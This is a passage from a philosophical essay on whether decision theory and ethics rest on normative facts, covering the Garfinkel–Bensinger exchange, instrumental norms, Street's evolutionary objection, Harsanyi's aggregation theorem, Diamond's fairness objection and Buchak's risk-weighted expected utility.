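| 5. Moral anti-realist | Reflection does not settle down in this way. Where it ends may depend on whether someone drank a cup of coffee first. | There are still facts about rationality, so agents that are already rational can call their utility functions their real values. |
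| 6. Normative anti-realist | There are no normative facts at all. | There are no facts about what is rational, so no decision theory is correct. |

Internalists believe that moral facts motivate anyone who recognises them, while externalists believe they may not. Wei Dai leaves aside whether moral sentences state facts or express attitudes, so his list has no separate entry for Gibbard's expressivism. It also leaves out values that distant civilisations might come to share by bargaining.

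Only normative anti-realism includes the claim that questions in decision theory have no correct answers. A moral anti-realist could adopt this position by also denying that there are facts about rationality, without changing any belief about morality.

How much they would give up depends on what belongs to decision theory. A moral anti-realist will say that a person's caution with money is neither correct nor incorrect if it is a preference, but that there may be a fact about how cautious to be if it is a rule for handling uncertainty. Refusing a risky job offer fits either description. Moral anti-realism is therefore incomplete until its defenders say which parts of a choice count as preferences.

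Wei Dai gives an example of how normative anti-realism might be true. Perhaps no decision theory does better than every other in every situation, and there is no obvious or widely accepted way to say which is best overall. The first claim is easy to establish, because for any theory one can imagine a world where people are punished for following it.

But this does not show that there are no facts about rational choice. The example relies on the assumption that only a decision theory's results could make it correct. Defenders of CDT who accept that one-boxers end up richer do not share this assumption. A lack of agreement about how to compare theories also does not show that every comparison is equally good.

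It is also possible that there are facts about rational choice but no single theory that captures them. Spencer (2019) defends such a view in *Rational Monism and Rational Pluralism*. In one of Spencer's cases, a chooser may take either an envelope containing $40 or one of two closed boxes, A and B, which contain $100 between them. A reliable predictor who wants to frustrate the chooser has put the whole $100 in B if she predicted A, in A if she predicted B, and $50 in each box if she predicted the envelope.

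Under CDT, the expected values of the two boxes add up to $100, whatever probabilities the chooser assigns. At least one box is therefore worth $50 or more, so CDT never permits taking the envelope. Yet anyone who takes a box will probably find it empty. Spencer thinks rational people take the envelope here, as EDT recommends, and take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, as CDT recommends.

He concludes that different quantities make options rational on different occasions, and that the relevant one is the best quantity that can guide the agent at the time. His argument relies on the kind of intuitive verdicts that DiGiovanni distrusts. The position is still coherent, so someone can deny that one decision theory is best everywhere without becoming a normative anti-realist.

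Wei Dai's alternatives don't include a position on which there are facts about values but none about decision theory. Someone might hold that cruelty is wrong whatever anyone thinks, but that no way of handling uncertainty is better than any other. This position would be awkward because it would imply that people should prevent cruelty but would not help them choose between a likely small success and an unlikely large one.

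### A theory of ends and a theory of means

Garfinkel argues that moral theories and decision theories are two parts of a complete account of what to do. Someone who combines hedonistic utilitarianism with evidential decision theory believes people should choose the act that, once taken, would lead them to expect the most happiness in the world. Someone who combines causal decision theory with the view that people should satisfy their own preferences believes they should choose the act that would cause the largest expected increase in how well those preferences are satisfied.

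A moral view's claim about what is valuable and its claim about decision theory can each be changed without changing the other. Imagine two hedonistic utilitarians who face Newcomb's problem and will give whatever they win to a hospital. They agree about how much happiness each sum would produce, but the one who accepts EDT takes one box and the one who accepts CDT takes both. Utilitarianism alone does not determine which of them is right. Academic writers often discuss decision theories as if people should pursue only their own desires, but Garfinkel points out that one can easily replace those desires with the welfare of all conscious beings.

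Garfinkel supports treating the two parts alike by citing Enoch's doubts about whether the moral label matters. Enoch calls the distinction between moral and other norms "shallow" compared with the distinction between what is normative and what is not. He gives the example of a law student wondering whether to become a philosopher instead. The student asks about happiness, money, their chances of being good at either job, how much political difference they could make, and whether their father's disappointment should count. Then they ask what makes most sense overall. Enoch observes that people in this position seem to be looking for the best answer rather than creating one.

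The example supports the idea that questions about risk and obligation both bear on a single decision. It is weaker evidence that the decision has a correct answer, since an anti-realist can agree that deliberation feels like a search for one. Outside deliberation, people still need to distinguish moral norms from other norms to decide whom to blame, as in Jill's case.

### Bensinger's three options

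Garfinkel set out this account in an online exchange in 2019 with Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky and Soares developed FDT. Bensinger had suggested that there are basically three things one could say about decision theory:

- It isn't normative.
- It is normative in the way that "murder is bad" is, which to Bensinger means that it expresses an arbitrary terminal value of human beings, something they want for its own sake.
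- It is normative in the way that probability theory is for those who want accurate beliefs, chess strategy for those who want to win, and medical advice for those who want to stay healthy.

Bensinger accepts either the first or the third. He argues that decision theorists study how to decide well given a set of terminal preferences, not which ways of deciding people happen to like. One could design an agent that valued deciding in the style of CDT for its own sake, but defenders of CDT think their rivals are mistaken, not that they have different values. Bensinger agrees that one side is mistaken, but he thinks it is the defenders of CDT.

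Garfinkel replied that the list misdescribes ethics. He takes a moral theory to be a claim about what people should do, not a description of what they ultimately want. On this view, utilitarianism fits the second option no better than CDT does, so Bensinger has not found a difference between them. Garfinkel added that if there are no normative truths, philosophers who study decision theory are mostly working on a question without an answer. In *Realism and Rationality*, he compares anti-realists who argue about the correct decision theory to an atheist who eagerly follows debates about which god is the true one.

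Bensinger preferred a comparison with ancient astronomy. Some Greeks believed the planets were intelligent beings, but many of their observations were true and useful. Similarly, philosophers who believe in a special property of rationality have formulated Newcomb's problem, EDT and CDT, which Bensinger considers valuable.

The two then argued about whether "rational" has a meaning that can't be put in other terms. Garfinkel thinks many philosophers use it this way. Parfit, for example, says a reason is something that counts in favour of an act or a belief, but admits that "counts in favour of" means much the same as "gives a reason for". Garfinkel finds such concepts somewhat suspicious but doesn't think everyone who uses them is confused, because no dictionary can define every word without circularity.

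Bensinger defines "reason" by imagining a robot that revises its hypotheses in light of observations and then picks the acts that those hypotheses suggest will achieve its goal. The robot needs a word for how strongly an observation supports a hypothesis, or a hypothesis supports an act. If it meets another robot and they agree on a joint goal, both may start to use the word for what serves that goal too. Bensinger claims that this covers much of what people mean by "reason". He traces the rest of what people call normativity to strong preferences and to the human habits of praising, encouraging and commanding.

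This account has trouble with the kind of dispute that Bensinger thinks is real. Suppose two robots that want money face Newcomb's problem, one following EDT and the other CDT. The first treats the predictor's accuracy as a reason to take one box, and the second does not. If each is only reporting which considerations its own program uses, neither is mistaken. The chess comparison has a similar weakness. The rules of chess determine who has won, but people can know exactly how much everyone received in Newcomb's problem and still disagree about who chose well.

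Bensinger suggests that the mistake might lie in ordinary ideas of choice and control, which he thinks are confused. He thinks that imagining predictors and copies exposes the confusion. For example, people assume that they can control physical events but not mathematical facts, although the output of their own decision procedure may be a mathematical fact. Some defenders of CDT might change their minds if they doubted this assumption. Others could accept everything Bensinger says about brains and algorithms and still hold that only an act's causal effects count in its favour, and the robot example does not help to persuade them.

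Garfinkel's last point in the exchange was that we should believe philosophers when they insist that they do not mean "suits my preferences" or "tends to win" by "rational". He conceded that their question may be confused but said it is a different question, and he doubted that answering it would reveal much about which strategies win.

### From instrumental norms to moral norms

Wei Dai objected to *Realism and Rationality* that few people deny every kind of normative fact, and that people are more often realists about rationality but anti-realists, subjectivists or relativists about morality. Another commenter quoted a 2016 survey of people connected with LessWrong that partly supports this. Of the 1,953 who chose a position, only 9.5 per cent were non-cognitivists and 5.1 per cent were error theorists. The most popular position, chosen by 39.5 per cent, was that a moral statement is true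 if an agent would accept it after rational deliberation. People who hold this view need some standard of rational deliberation.

Garfinkel answered that the middle position shares the difficulties of moral realism, because a fact that people should satisfy their own preferences would be as mysterious as a fact that they should promote everyone's happiness. He similarly criticized a popular series of blog posts that attacks the idea of "shoulds" and then seems to conclude that readers should just do what they want. If there are no facts about what people should do, he argued, it no more follows that they should do what they want than that they should open souvenir shops.

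Philosophers have developed this argument mainly for the instrumental norm, the principle that one ought to take the means to one's ends. In *The Authority of Reason*, Hampton (1998) challenges the widespread assumption that instrumental reasons can be understood without appeal to objective authority. A person's reason to buy a train ticket depends on their desire to travel. But the norm that they ought to act on such desires is not itself a desire, and it is supposed to apply to people whatever they want. Hampton argues that naturalists, who accept only what fits a scientific picture of the world, must therefore reject this norm if they reject moral norms. In the chapter *Instrumental Reasoning and the Methodology of Science*, she extends the point to science, arguing that the naturalists' case against objective morality depends on the kind of norm they reject.

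A naturalist might say that people have a general desire to take the means to their ends. James Dreier argued in 1997 that such a desire could not replace the norm. If someone wants to pass an exam and knows that they must study, but is not moved to study, a further desire to take the means to their ends will not help, because they would also have to be moved to take the means to satisfying that desire.

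Parfit, whom Garfinkel quotes, applies a similar argument to beliefs. If there were decisive reasons to believe that there are no normative truths, the existence of those reasons would itself be a normative truth. Parfit admits that this may not refute the sceptic, since an argument could succeed even if it undermined itself. But the argument does make it harder to reject norms for action while keeping norms for belief.

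#### Whether "if you want" removes the problem

The most common reply is that advice about means only states facts about causes. "If you want to get to the bakery, turn left" means that the bakery is to the left. One of Garfinkel's commenters gave the example "If you want to murder someone without getting caught, you should plan carefully", which a speaker can believe without approving of murder. On this reading, someone can accept much advice about rationality without accepting any normative facts.

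Garfinkel agreed that many, but not all, such sentences work this way. Suppose someone says that Bayesian methods lead to the truth given unlimited evidence and computing power, so people who want to understand the world should be Bayesians. A critic might reply that human lives are finite and a more cautious method would better protect people from being badly wrong about important matters. The critic rejects the advice but accepts the mathematical result, so the advice must go beyond that result.

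Garfinkel's lottery ticket is a similar case. Suppose a friend says, "If you want to win, buy the ticket." If he means that the buyer will come out ahead, the claim is almost certainly false. If he means that buying has the higher expected payoff, even people who would keep their dollar agree. The reply works for the bakery because turning left is a sure way to get there. When the results are uncertain, listeners can accept all the facts about causes and probabilities and still wonder whether to follow the advice.

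*Defending Instrumental Reason* (1998) answers Hampton by arguing that instrumental norms are no more problematic than the norms of deductive reasoning. This argument helps against a critic who accepts logic and doubts only practical norms, but it does not answer Parfit, who thinks that norms for belief raise the same question.

#### Doing without the instrumental norm

Stephen Finlay agrees that the two kinds of norm must be accepted or rejected together, and he rejects both. In *Against All Reason?*, written between 2000 and 2003, he argues that taking the means to one's ends is not a command of reason. For something to be a command of reason, he holds, people must be able to violate it, and it must be so evidently reasonable that nobody can intelligibly challenge it.

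Finlay then tries to state the norm. If it requires people to take the means to whatever they desire, then a man who wants to give his wife a sapphire ring must steal one when stealing is the only way to get it. A more reasonable norm would require him either to steal the ring or to give up the end. But then someone who values world peace, and believes that only the slaughter of half the world's population would bring it about, would have to stop valuing peace. The norm should apparently cover only ends that people have committed themselves to pursuing. Finlay argues that nobody can be committed to an end in the relevant sense without taking a step they believe is sufficient for it. He concludes that no version of the norm meets both conditions.

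Finlay deals mainly with means that a person believes are necessary, and concedes that he would need to extend his argument to cover people who choose a worse means over a better one. Most of decision theory concerns choices between better and worse means. People can violate the rule to maximise expected utility, for example by adding up the figures wrongly, so the rule meets Finlay's first condition. But it fails the second, because people who give extra weight to bad outcomes challenge it intelligibly. By Finlay's standards, then, expected utility maximisation is even less plausible as a command of pure reason than the advice to take the necessary means.

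Whether people can violate the rule also depends on what a preference is. Hubin (2001), in *The Groundless Normativity of Instrumental Rationality*, compares a badly designed theory of rationality to the king in *The Little Prince*, who is never disobeyed because he commands only what his subjects will do anyway. If economists define a person's preferences as whatever the person chooses, nobody can fail to maximise their own utility. On this definition, even paying to end up where one started is not a failure. Hubin imagines a man at a spa who pays a dollar to enter the hot tub, another for the sauna, another for the pool, and another to return to the hot tub. Nobody considers him irrational, since he wanted some time in each, but one could not distinguish him from a person with circular preferences by his behaviour alone.

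Hubin blames the definition of preference, not the instrumental theory, and rejects Hampton's demand for a deeper authority. Critics suppose that if reasons for means come from reasons for ends, there must also be reasons for the ends, which desires cannot supply. Hubin thinks this misunderstands the theory, and that instrumental rationality can be normative without such a foundation. A realist will find that unsatisfying, but realists' justifications also end somewhere. Garfinkel's only answer to why people should care about doing what they should do is that they should.

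#### Arguments that lead on to ends

Some philosophers think that anyone who accepts the instrumental norm must also accept norms about ends. Korsgaard (1997), in *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, argues that people can be required to take the means to their ends only if other principles direct them to adopt certain ends. If she is right, we cannot reject ethics and keep decision theory. Finlay, who rejects norms about ends, treats this connection as a further reason to reject the instrumental norm.

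Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, tries to derive particular ends. He starts from the Humean idea that to be an agent is to have two capacities, one for finding out what the world is like and one for satisfying one's desires in it. An ideal agent has these capacities fully and exercises them in a way that small changes in circumstances would not disrupt. But an agent's earlier self might choose to deceive or sabotage its later self, and other agents might do the same. Smith infers that ideal agents must want all agents to have these capacities and must want not to interfere with anyone's use of them. This gives two moral principles, which people must weigh against a large non-moral part of ethics.

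A follower of Hume can object to the word "robustly". Someone who reasons well and gets what they want today because nobody happens to be interfering does not seem to be a worse agent than someone with guaranteed protection. Smith needs the stronger standard, but a person who doubts moral facts has little reason to accept it.

### Street's evolutionary objection

Realists about both ethics and decision theory face an objection from Sharon Street that Garfinkel, who is sympathetic to realism, considers especially hard to answer. Natural selection shaped human brains but did not select for accurate intuitions about normative facts, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if people's intuitions matched those facts. Facts about what people should do might still exist, but people would have no way of detecting them.

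Natural selection favours animals that take effective means. This explains why people are fairly good at judging what their acts will cause, but not why they would be right about whether to maximise expected utility or to give extra weight to bad outcomes. Selection would favour any attitude to risk that helped people leave descendants, whether or not it was rational. So the fact that selection favours effective means does not show that decision theory is safer than ethics here.

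In a comment on *Six Plausible Meta-Ethical Alternatives*, one reader suggested that evolution could lead people to normative facts as it leads them to physical ones. The comparison is doubtful because, although a cliff kills animals that fail to notice it, a further fact that they should avoid cliffs does them no additional harm. Someone who treats decision theory as Bensinger treats chess can avoid Street's objection, because people can check which strategies win once they have agreed what winning is. This reply is not available to those who believe in a further truth about which strategy is rational.

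### Reflection without normative facts

A commenter on *Realism and Rationality* described giving up realism, the view that there are normative facts, while remaining very interested in both normative ethics and decision theory. The commenter now thinks about these subjects differently, and illustrates the change with imagined aliens who don't believe in induction, the practice of expecting the future to resemble the past. A realist says that the aliens are making a mistake, while the anti-realist keeps using induction but doubts that anyone could explain the mistake without assuming the standard that the aliens reject.

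DiGiovanni's *How to not do decision theory backwards* distinguishes two ways of reporting an intuition, which helps to explain how an anti-realist can still reflect on principles. People sometimes report an intuition as evidence, as when a doctor has a hunch that a patient is ill, and its reliability then matters. They may also report an intuition simply to express how compelling they find a principle. Street's objection applies to intuitions used as evidence of independent normative facts. It does not apply to an anti-realist who says that a principle seems compelling on reflection, because that person is not claiming to have detected any such facts.

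DiGiovanni applies the same method to decision theory, ethics and epistemology. One of his examples concerns the complaint that followers of EDT merely "manage the news" by choosing acts that indicate good outcomes without causing them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith responds by asking what it means to make a difference in a world where physics fixes both the past and the future. If people can make a difference to a future that is already determined, it may be no stranger to say that they make a difference to the past. A reader can judge this argument without first asking whether EDT is true, and can examine a principle about the value of equality in the same way, by considering what would make equality worth having.

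Garfinkel doubts that a committed anti-realist can be uncertain which norms are correct, since on their view none are. The anti-realist can still be uncertain which principles they would accept after more thought. Wei Dai distinguishes reflection that settles down from reflection that does not, and this distinction applies here too, because someone's views about causation and risk may depend on which arguments they hear first. Suppose that two people with the same ends reflect for years, and one comes to accept CDT and the other EDT. A realist who thinks exactly one decision theory is correct must say that at least one of them is wrong. An anti-realist can look for errors in their reasoning, such as a false belief about a predictor's accuracy, but may find none.

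## Gambling with other people's welfare

Someone facing Newcomb's boxes risks only their own money, but doctors, parents and governments take risks with other people's welfare, which makes it harder to separate rules for handling uncertainty from ethics. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered a society whose members all obey the usual axioms of rational choice, as does an observer who judges on behalf of them all. He proved that, given one weak further condition, the observer must rank prospects by a weighted sum of the members' utilities. This looks very much like utilitarianism, although none of the premises mentions adding different people's utilities together.

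### The axioms and the theorem

The axioms are those from which von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility. They apply to prospects, which assign probabilities to possible outcomes. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, use a version with four axioms, which come to this:

- Completeness: of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good.
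- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of a third prospect into both A and B does not change how they compare.
- Continuity: if A is better than B, and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse than B.

Harsanyi's further condition is that the observer is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in the society is. Mongin (1994) states the conclusion as

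u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ + b,

where u is the observer's utility, u₁ to uₙ are the utilities of the n members, a₁ to aₙ are their weights, and b is a constant that makes no difference to any comparison.

The weights need not be positive. An observer who subtracted Bob's utility from Ann's would still be indifferent whenever both of them were. To exclude such an observer, we have to add the condition that the observer prefers one prospect to another whenever somebody does and nobody has the opposite preference. Harsanyi later adopted a condition of this kind.

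Gustafsson and Kowalczyk explain the theorem with an example in which Ann and Bob both like bananas best and coconuts least, so each has a utility of 1 for a banana and 0 for a coconut. Ann's utility for an apple is a, meaning she is indifferent between an apple and a gamble that gives her a banana with probability a and a coconut otherwise. Bob's utility for a strawberry is s. The observer assigns a utility of 1 to both getting bananas and 0 to both getting coconuts. U(apple, strawberry) is the observer's utility for Ann getting an apple and Bob a strawberry. They then consider two ways of tossing a coin.

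| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a strawberry | Both get coconuts |
| Second toss | Ann gets an apple, Bob a coconut | Ann gets a coconut, Bob a strawberry |

Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut either way, so she is indifferent between the tosses. Bob is indifferent for the same reason. The observer must therefore be indifferent too, and because the observer maximises expected utility,

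½U(apple, strawberry) + ½ × 0 = ½U(apple, coconut) + ½U(coconut, strawberry)

U(apple, strawberry) = U(apple, coconut) + U(coconut, strawberry).

The observer's utility has now split into a part for Ann and a part for Bob. Suppose next that Bob gets a coconut whatever happens. Ann is indifferent between an apple and her gamble on a banana, and Bob is unaffected, so the observer must be indifferent as well. This makes U(apple, coconut) equal to a × U(banana, coconut). If we call U(banana, coconut) Ann's weight, w, and U(coconut, banana) Bob's weight, v, then

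U(apple, strawberry) = wa + vs.

The argument depends mostly on the comparison of the two tosses, and that comparison involves a moral judgment. In the first toss, Ann and Bob do well or badly together. In the second, one of them is certain to end up with a coconut while the other gets a fruit they like. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the first toss even though Ann and Bob don't mind which one takes place. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, therefore counts a belief in the intrinsic value of equality as a principled reason to reject conditions like Harsanyi's. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015) call the condition "ethically loaded". They do not apply the phrase to the axioms of expected utility, but other critics of Harsanyi have found moral content in those axioms too.

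### Harsanyi's claim and Rawls's retraction

Harsanyi concluded from his work that ethics is a branch of the theory of rational behaviour. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977, reprinted in Sen and Williams's 1982 *Utilitarianism and beyond*), he divides that theory into individual choice, game theory and ethics, and defines ethics as the theory of rational behaviour in the service of society's common interests. He argues that theorists in each branch derive a more convenient rule from axioms or a model of choice. For individual choice under risk, the rule is to maximise expected utility, and for ethics it is to maximise the average utility of everyone in society.

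Harsanyi holds the observer to the axioms because he thinks people deciding what is in the common interest should be at least as rational as they are when looking after themselves. This is persuasive if the axioms are like rules of arithmetic, which a treasurer should follow as carefully with other people's money as with their own. It is less persuasive if there are good reasons to treat a risk to several people differently from a risk to one.

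Harsanyi's ethics also depends on more than rationality. He imagines a millionaire who prefers capitalism to socialism because he would be a badly paid official under socialism. Harsanyi accepts that this may be a very reasonable personal preference. To make a moral judgement, though, the millionaire would have to choose as if he had an equal chance of occupying any position in either society. Decision theory does not require a rational millionaire to choose this way, and Harsanyi credits almost all the moral content of his theory to Adam Smith, Kant and the utilitarians. He treats ethics as a branch of rational choice because it concerns what impartial people should choose, whereas Gauthier hoped to show that self-interested people have reason to be moral.

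Rawls once made a similar claim in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), describing the theory of justice as part of the theory of rational choice, and "perhaps the most significant part". He disowned the remark in a footnote to a 1985 article, and in his last book on the subject he called it "simply a mistake" (quoted in full in Wolff 2015). There he explains that the remark would make his theory Hobbesian, as many people interpret Hobbes, when he meant it to be Kantian. The people behind his veil of ignorance do reason as rational choosers, but they are part of a theory of what is reasonable between citizens, and he did not intend to derive justice from rationality alone.

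Wolff finds this "a bit rich", because he believes that Rawls started with the idea of deriving justice from rationality and that only this idea made the theory interesting. A reader replied that Rawls had always used the veil of ignorance to represent a shared sense of fairness. Gauthier, in *Morality, Rational Choice, and Semantic Representation*, also welcomes the retraction, because Rawls never showed that principles of justice are principles of rational choice. Wolff may be right about what Rawls originally hoped to do, but the reader is right about the argument. People who know their own talents and income could rationally use that knowledge in bargaining, and Rawls takes it away because using it would be unfair.

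### Diamond's coin

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to the axioms themselves. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. The hospital can toss a coin or give the kidney to Ann outright. *Fairness and risk attitudes* sets out a choice of this form in a table like the one below.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin | Ann gets the kidney | Bob gets the kidney |
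| Give it to Ann | Ann gets the kidney | Ann gets the kidney |

An impartial observer thinks it equally good for Ann or Bob to get the kidney. Diamond thinks that tossing a coin is still better than giving it to Ann, because the toss gives Bob a "fair shake". Expected utility theory rules out this preference. If the outcome has a utility of 1 whichever patient gets the kidney, the toss has an expected utility of ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, the same as giving it to Ann.

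Independence is the axiom responsible. The prospects "Bob gets the kidney" and "Ann gets the kidney" are equally good. Mixing each with an even chance that Ann gets it turns the first into the coin toss and leaves the second a certainty that Ann gets the kidney. Independence implies that the two are still equally good. If Ann needed the kidney slightly more than Bob did, Independence would imply that the toss is worse than giving it to her for certain.

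When only one person is affected, tossing a coin between two equally good options seems no better than just choosing one. Someone who finds two meals equally appealing can order either, since they lose nothing by missing the other. But when two people need the same kidney, the one who misses out gets nothing in exchange, and may reasonably ask whether they ever had a chance. Harsanyi's appeal to high standards of rationality does not answer that complaint, because Diamond is not asking the observer to choose less carefully.

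Broome, who has done much to popularise Harsanyi's theorem, has developed a theory of fairness that supports the toss. As *Treating Broome Fairly* explains, fairness in this theory depends on how people fare relative to one another, so nobody can tell whether Bob has been treated fairly by looking at Bob alone. People with equal claims should be treated equally. For indivisible goods, *Fairness and the Strengths of Agents' Claims* (2016) says that Broome recommends a lottery in which each person's chance is proportional to the strength of their claim. If Ann's claim is twice as strong as Bob's, she should have a two-thirds chance. This conflicts with Independence more sharply than Diamond's case does, because the observer now thinks it better for Ann to get the kidney and still gives Bob a chance. James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood find weighted lotteries unacceptable for indivisible goods.

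#### Writing fairness into the outcomes

A defender of the axioms can reply that the table leaves out whether the kidney was given by a fair toss. Suppose a transplant after a fair toss has a utility of 1.1 and one without a toss has a utility of 1. The toss then has an expected utility of 1.1, compared with 1 for giving the kidney to Ann outright, so the observer can prefer the toss without violating Independence.

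*Fairness and risk attitudes* grants that this reply is partly right, but asks whether anyone can redescribe the outcomes without contradiction. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms apply to every mixture of the outcomes, including one in which Ann is certain to get the kidney after a fair toss between her and Bob. The observer would have to rank this prospect, although it could not exist because a fair toss would give Bob a chance of winning.

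Another worry is that redescribing outcomes in this way could protect the axioms from any counterexample. Someone who pays to swap X for Y, Y for Z and Z for X might say that X after three swaps is a different outcome from X before them. To keep the axioms from becoming empty, we have to say which differences between outcomes a rational person may care about, and counting fairness among them is a moral judgement. Independence could then be neutral between moral views, but only because we had already used moral judgements to distinguish the outcomes.

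Harsanyi's other condition causes trouble too. Suppose that a hospital official privately likes one of the two patients and will give that person the kidney. Neither patient knows which of them it is, so each has an even chance, as with the coin. If unfairness is not itself bad for the patients, both are indifferent between the official and the coin, and Harsanyi's condition requires the observer to be indifferent as well. An observer who prefers the coin must reject the condition or hold that unfair treatment harms people even when they never find out about it. Either position is defensible, but neither follows from a theory of rational choice.

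### What the utilities measure

Even someone who accepts all of Harsanyi's premises might not be a utilitarian. Utilitarians believe that one outcome is better than another if it contains more total welfare. The utilities in Harsanyi's theorem come from people's rankings of gambles. Amartya Sen and John Weymark pointed out that these utilities might not measure welfare, in which case the observer who adds them up is not calculating total welfare.

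Gustafsson and Kowalczyk illustrate the objection with a person whose utility is the square root of their welfare, much like the agent who refused the lottery ticket. Assume that everyone is like this, and compare a society in which two people each have 5 units of welfare with one in which the first has 10 and the second has none. Total welfare is 10 in both. The sums of utilities are

√5 + √5 ≈ 4.47 and √10 + √0 ≈ 3.16,

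so the observer prefers the equal society. This observer obeys the axioms and satisfies Harsanyi's condition, but is a prioritarian, someone who believes that a gain in welfare matters more when it goes to a person who is badly off.

The theorem connects attitudes to risk with the ethics of inequality. A person whose utility is the square root of their welfare is cautious, and would refuse to bet all their welfare on an even chance of doubling it. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk show that if everyone has the same relation between utility and welfare, this kind of caution corresponds to giving priority to the worse off, and neutrality about risks to welfare corresponds to utilitarianism. Someone who accepts Harsanyi's premises therefore can't decide how cautious people should be about their own welfare without also taking a position on inequality.

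Harsanyi denied that his utilities measure only a taste for gambling. He imagines a Mr X who pays $5 for a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1,000. At those odds, Mr X must care about winning the prize at least 1,000 times as much as he cares about losing $5, even though the prize is only 200 times the stake, perhaps because he badly needs the deposit for a car. If somebody has risked their life to get a university education, Harsanyi takes this as good evidence that education matters enormously to them, and sees nothing wrong with giving it high social priority. But a reckless person and a person with a desperate need may accept the same bet. If Harsanyi infers utility from bets alone, he has to credit both with the same strength of desire.

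Greaves defends Harsanyi in another way, calling the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". She argues that before decision theory existed, "well-being" had no definite quantitative meaning. People could judge that one life was better than another, but had no settled way to say by how much. Similarly, a cube with sides twice as long as another's has four times the surface and eight times the volume, so there is no single answer to how much bigger it is. Utilities based on gambles give "how much better" a precise meaning, and Greaves thinks that Harsanyi was entitled to adopt it.

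If Greaves is right, it makes little sense to ask whether Harsanyi's utilities are proportional to welfare. But welfare could also be measured by finding how many years in poor health are as good for a person as one year in good health, and this may give different numbers from asking about gambles. Hedonists who think that pleasures have a definite intensity will also reject Greaves's claim that there was nothing definite to measure. For them, whether to be cautious about welfare is still a real question, and the theorem makes the importance of inequality depend on the answer.

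### Extra weight for bad outcomes

People can be cautious within expected utility theory only if their utilities rise more slowly as things get better for them. Lara Buchak's *Risk and Rationality* (2013) defends a different kind of caution. Risk-weighted expected utility allows someone to give extra weight to worse outcomes even after their utilities have taken into account everything they care about in each outcome. With outcomes x₁ to xₙ, ordered from worst to best, the value of a gamble is

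u(x₁) + r(p₂)[u(x₂) − u(x₁)] + … + r(pₙ)[u(xₙ) − u(xₙ₋₁)],

where p₂ is the probability of getting x₂ or something better, p₃ is the probability of getting x₃ or something better, and so on. One starts with the worst outcome, which the gamble is certain to match or beat, and adds each possible improvement in turn. The function r determines how much a given chance of improvement counts. It rises from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula gives ordinary expected utility.

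Suppose that a gamble offers an even chance of a utility of 96 or 0, and that the alternative is a sure 40. The expected utility of the gamble is ½ × 96 = 48, so a follower of expected utility takes it. Someone with r(p) = p² calculates

0 + (½)² × (96 − 0) = ¼ × 96 = 24

and refuses.

The example presupposes that the numbers 96 and 40 mean something apart from the person's choices among gambles. Theorists who derive utilities from preferences can't ask whether a person is combining real utilities correctly. They have to ask whether the person's preferences obey the axioms, and a person with r(p) = p² can break Independence. Mix an 80 per cent chance of 96 into both options. The safe option becomes an 80 per cent chance of 96 and a 20 per cent chance of 40, and the gamble becomes a 90 per cent chance of 96 and a 10 per cent chance of 0. Their values are now

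40 + 0.8² × 56 = 75.84 and 0.9² × 96 = 77.76,

so the same person prefers the gamble.

Whether this is a mistake depends partly on how much plans matter. If the 80 per cent chance comes first and fails, the person is back at the original choice between a sure 40 and an even chance of 96 or 0. They had planned to gamble at this point, but will now want the 40. A follower of expected utility will call this change irrational. Buchak's defenders can reply that the person was judging the whole plan, and that the likelihood of ending badly is a feature of the plan rather than of any one outcome. This dispute resembles the one about the buyer who pays on Monday to avoid a purchase on Tuesday.

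Buchak holds that rational people may differ in r just as they may differ in what they want. When someone risks only their own welfare, the choice between 48 and 24 is therefore close to a matter of taste. A friend might think the refusal foolish, but nobody can justly complain that it wronged them.

### Deciding for somebody else

Rowe describes a case in which the person at risk can't choose. Ann is now a young child who will soon go blind unless Tessa, a stranger who wants to do the right thing, treats her. Treatment A has an even chance of curing Ann completely, for a utility of 1, or leaving her blind, for a utility of 0.65. Treatment B will certainly restore partial sight, for a utility of 0.8. The expected utility of treatment A is

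½ × 1 + ½ × 0.65 = 0.825,

slightly more than that of treatment B. With r(p) = p², treatment A is worth only 0.65 + ¼ × 0.35 ≈ 0.74.

If attitudes to risk are tastes, it is unclear whose taste should decide. Ann is too young to have a settled attitude, and it would be strange for her sight to depend on whether the stranger who found her happened to be bold or cautious. Either there is a correct attitude for everyone, as followers of expected utility believe, or Tessa needs a rule for taking risks on behalf of others. Buchak has proposed that we follow the other person's attitude to risk if we know it, and otherwise assume the most cautious attitude that is reasonable. On this view Tessa should choose treatment B if an attitude as cautious as r(p) = p² is reasonable.

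The rule is attractive because people who lose a gamble they never agreed to have a stronger complaint than people who lose their own bets. But it is not a neutral default, because Tessa gives up some expected benefit to Ann by following it, and a critic may say that a child who misses a good chance of full sight has a complaint too. The definition of "reasonable" also has to exclude some attitudes, such as attending only to the worst possible outcome, and Buchak's formula does not do this by itself. The rule tells people how to treat those who depend on them, so it seems to belong to ethics even if individual attitudes to risk do not. Tessa's problem would be harder if she were also unsure which attitude is right.

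The two kinds of caution differ more when many people are at risk. Suppose a health service can offer each of 1,000 patients either the sure 40 or the even chance of 96 or 0, with a separate draw for each patient, and that we can compare their utilities. If all of them got the gamble, about 500 would end up with 96 and about 500 with 0. The average would almost certainly fall between 43 and 53, so there is almost no risk of it being below 40. Buchak lists this kind of averaging over repeated trials among the attractions of maximising expected value.

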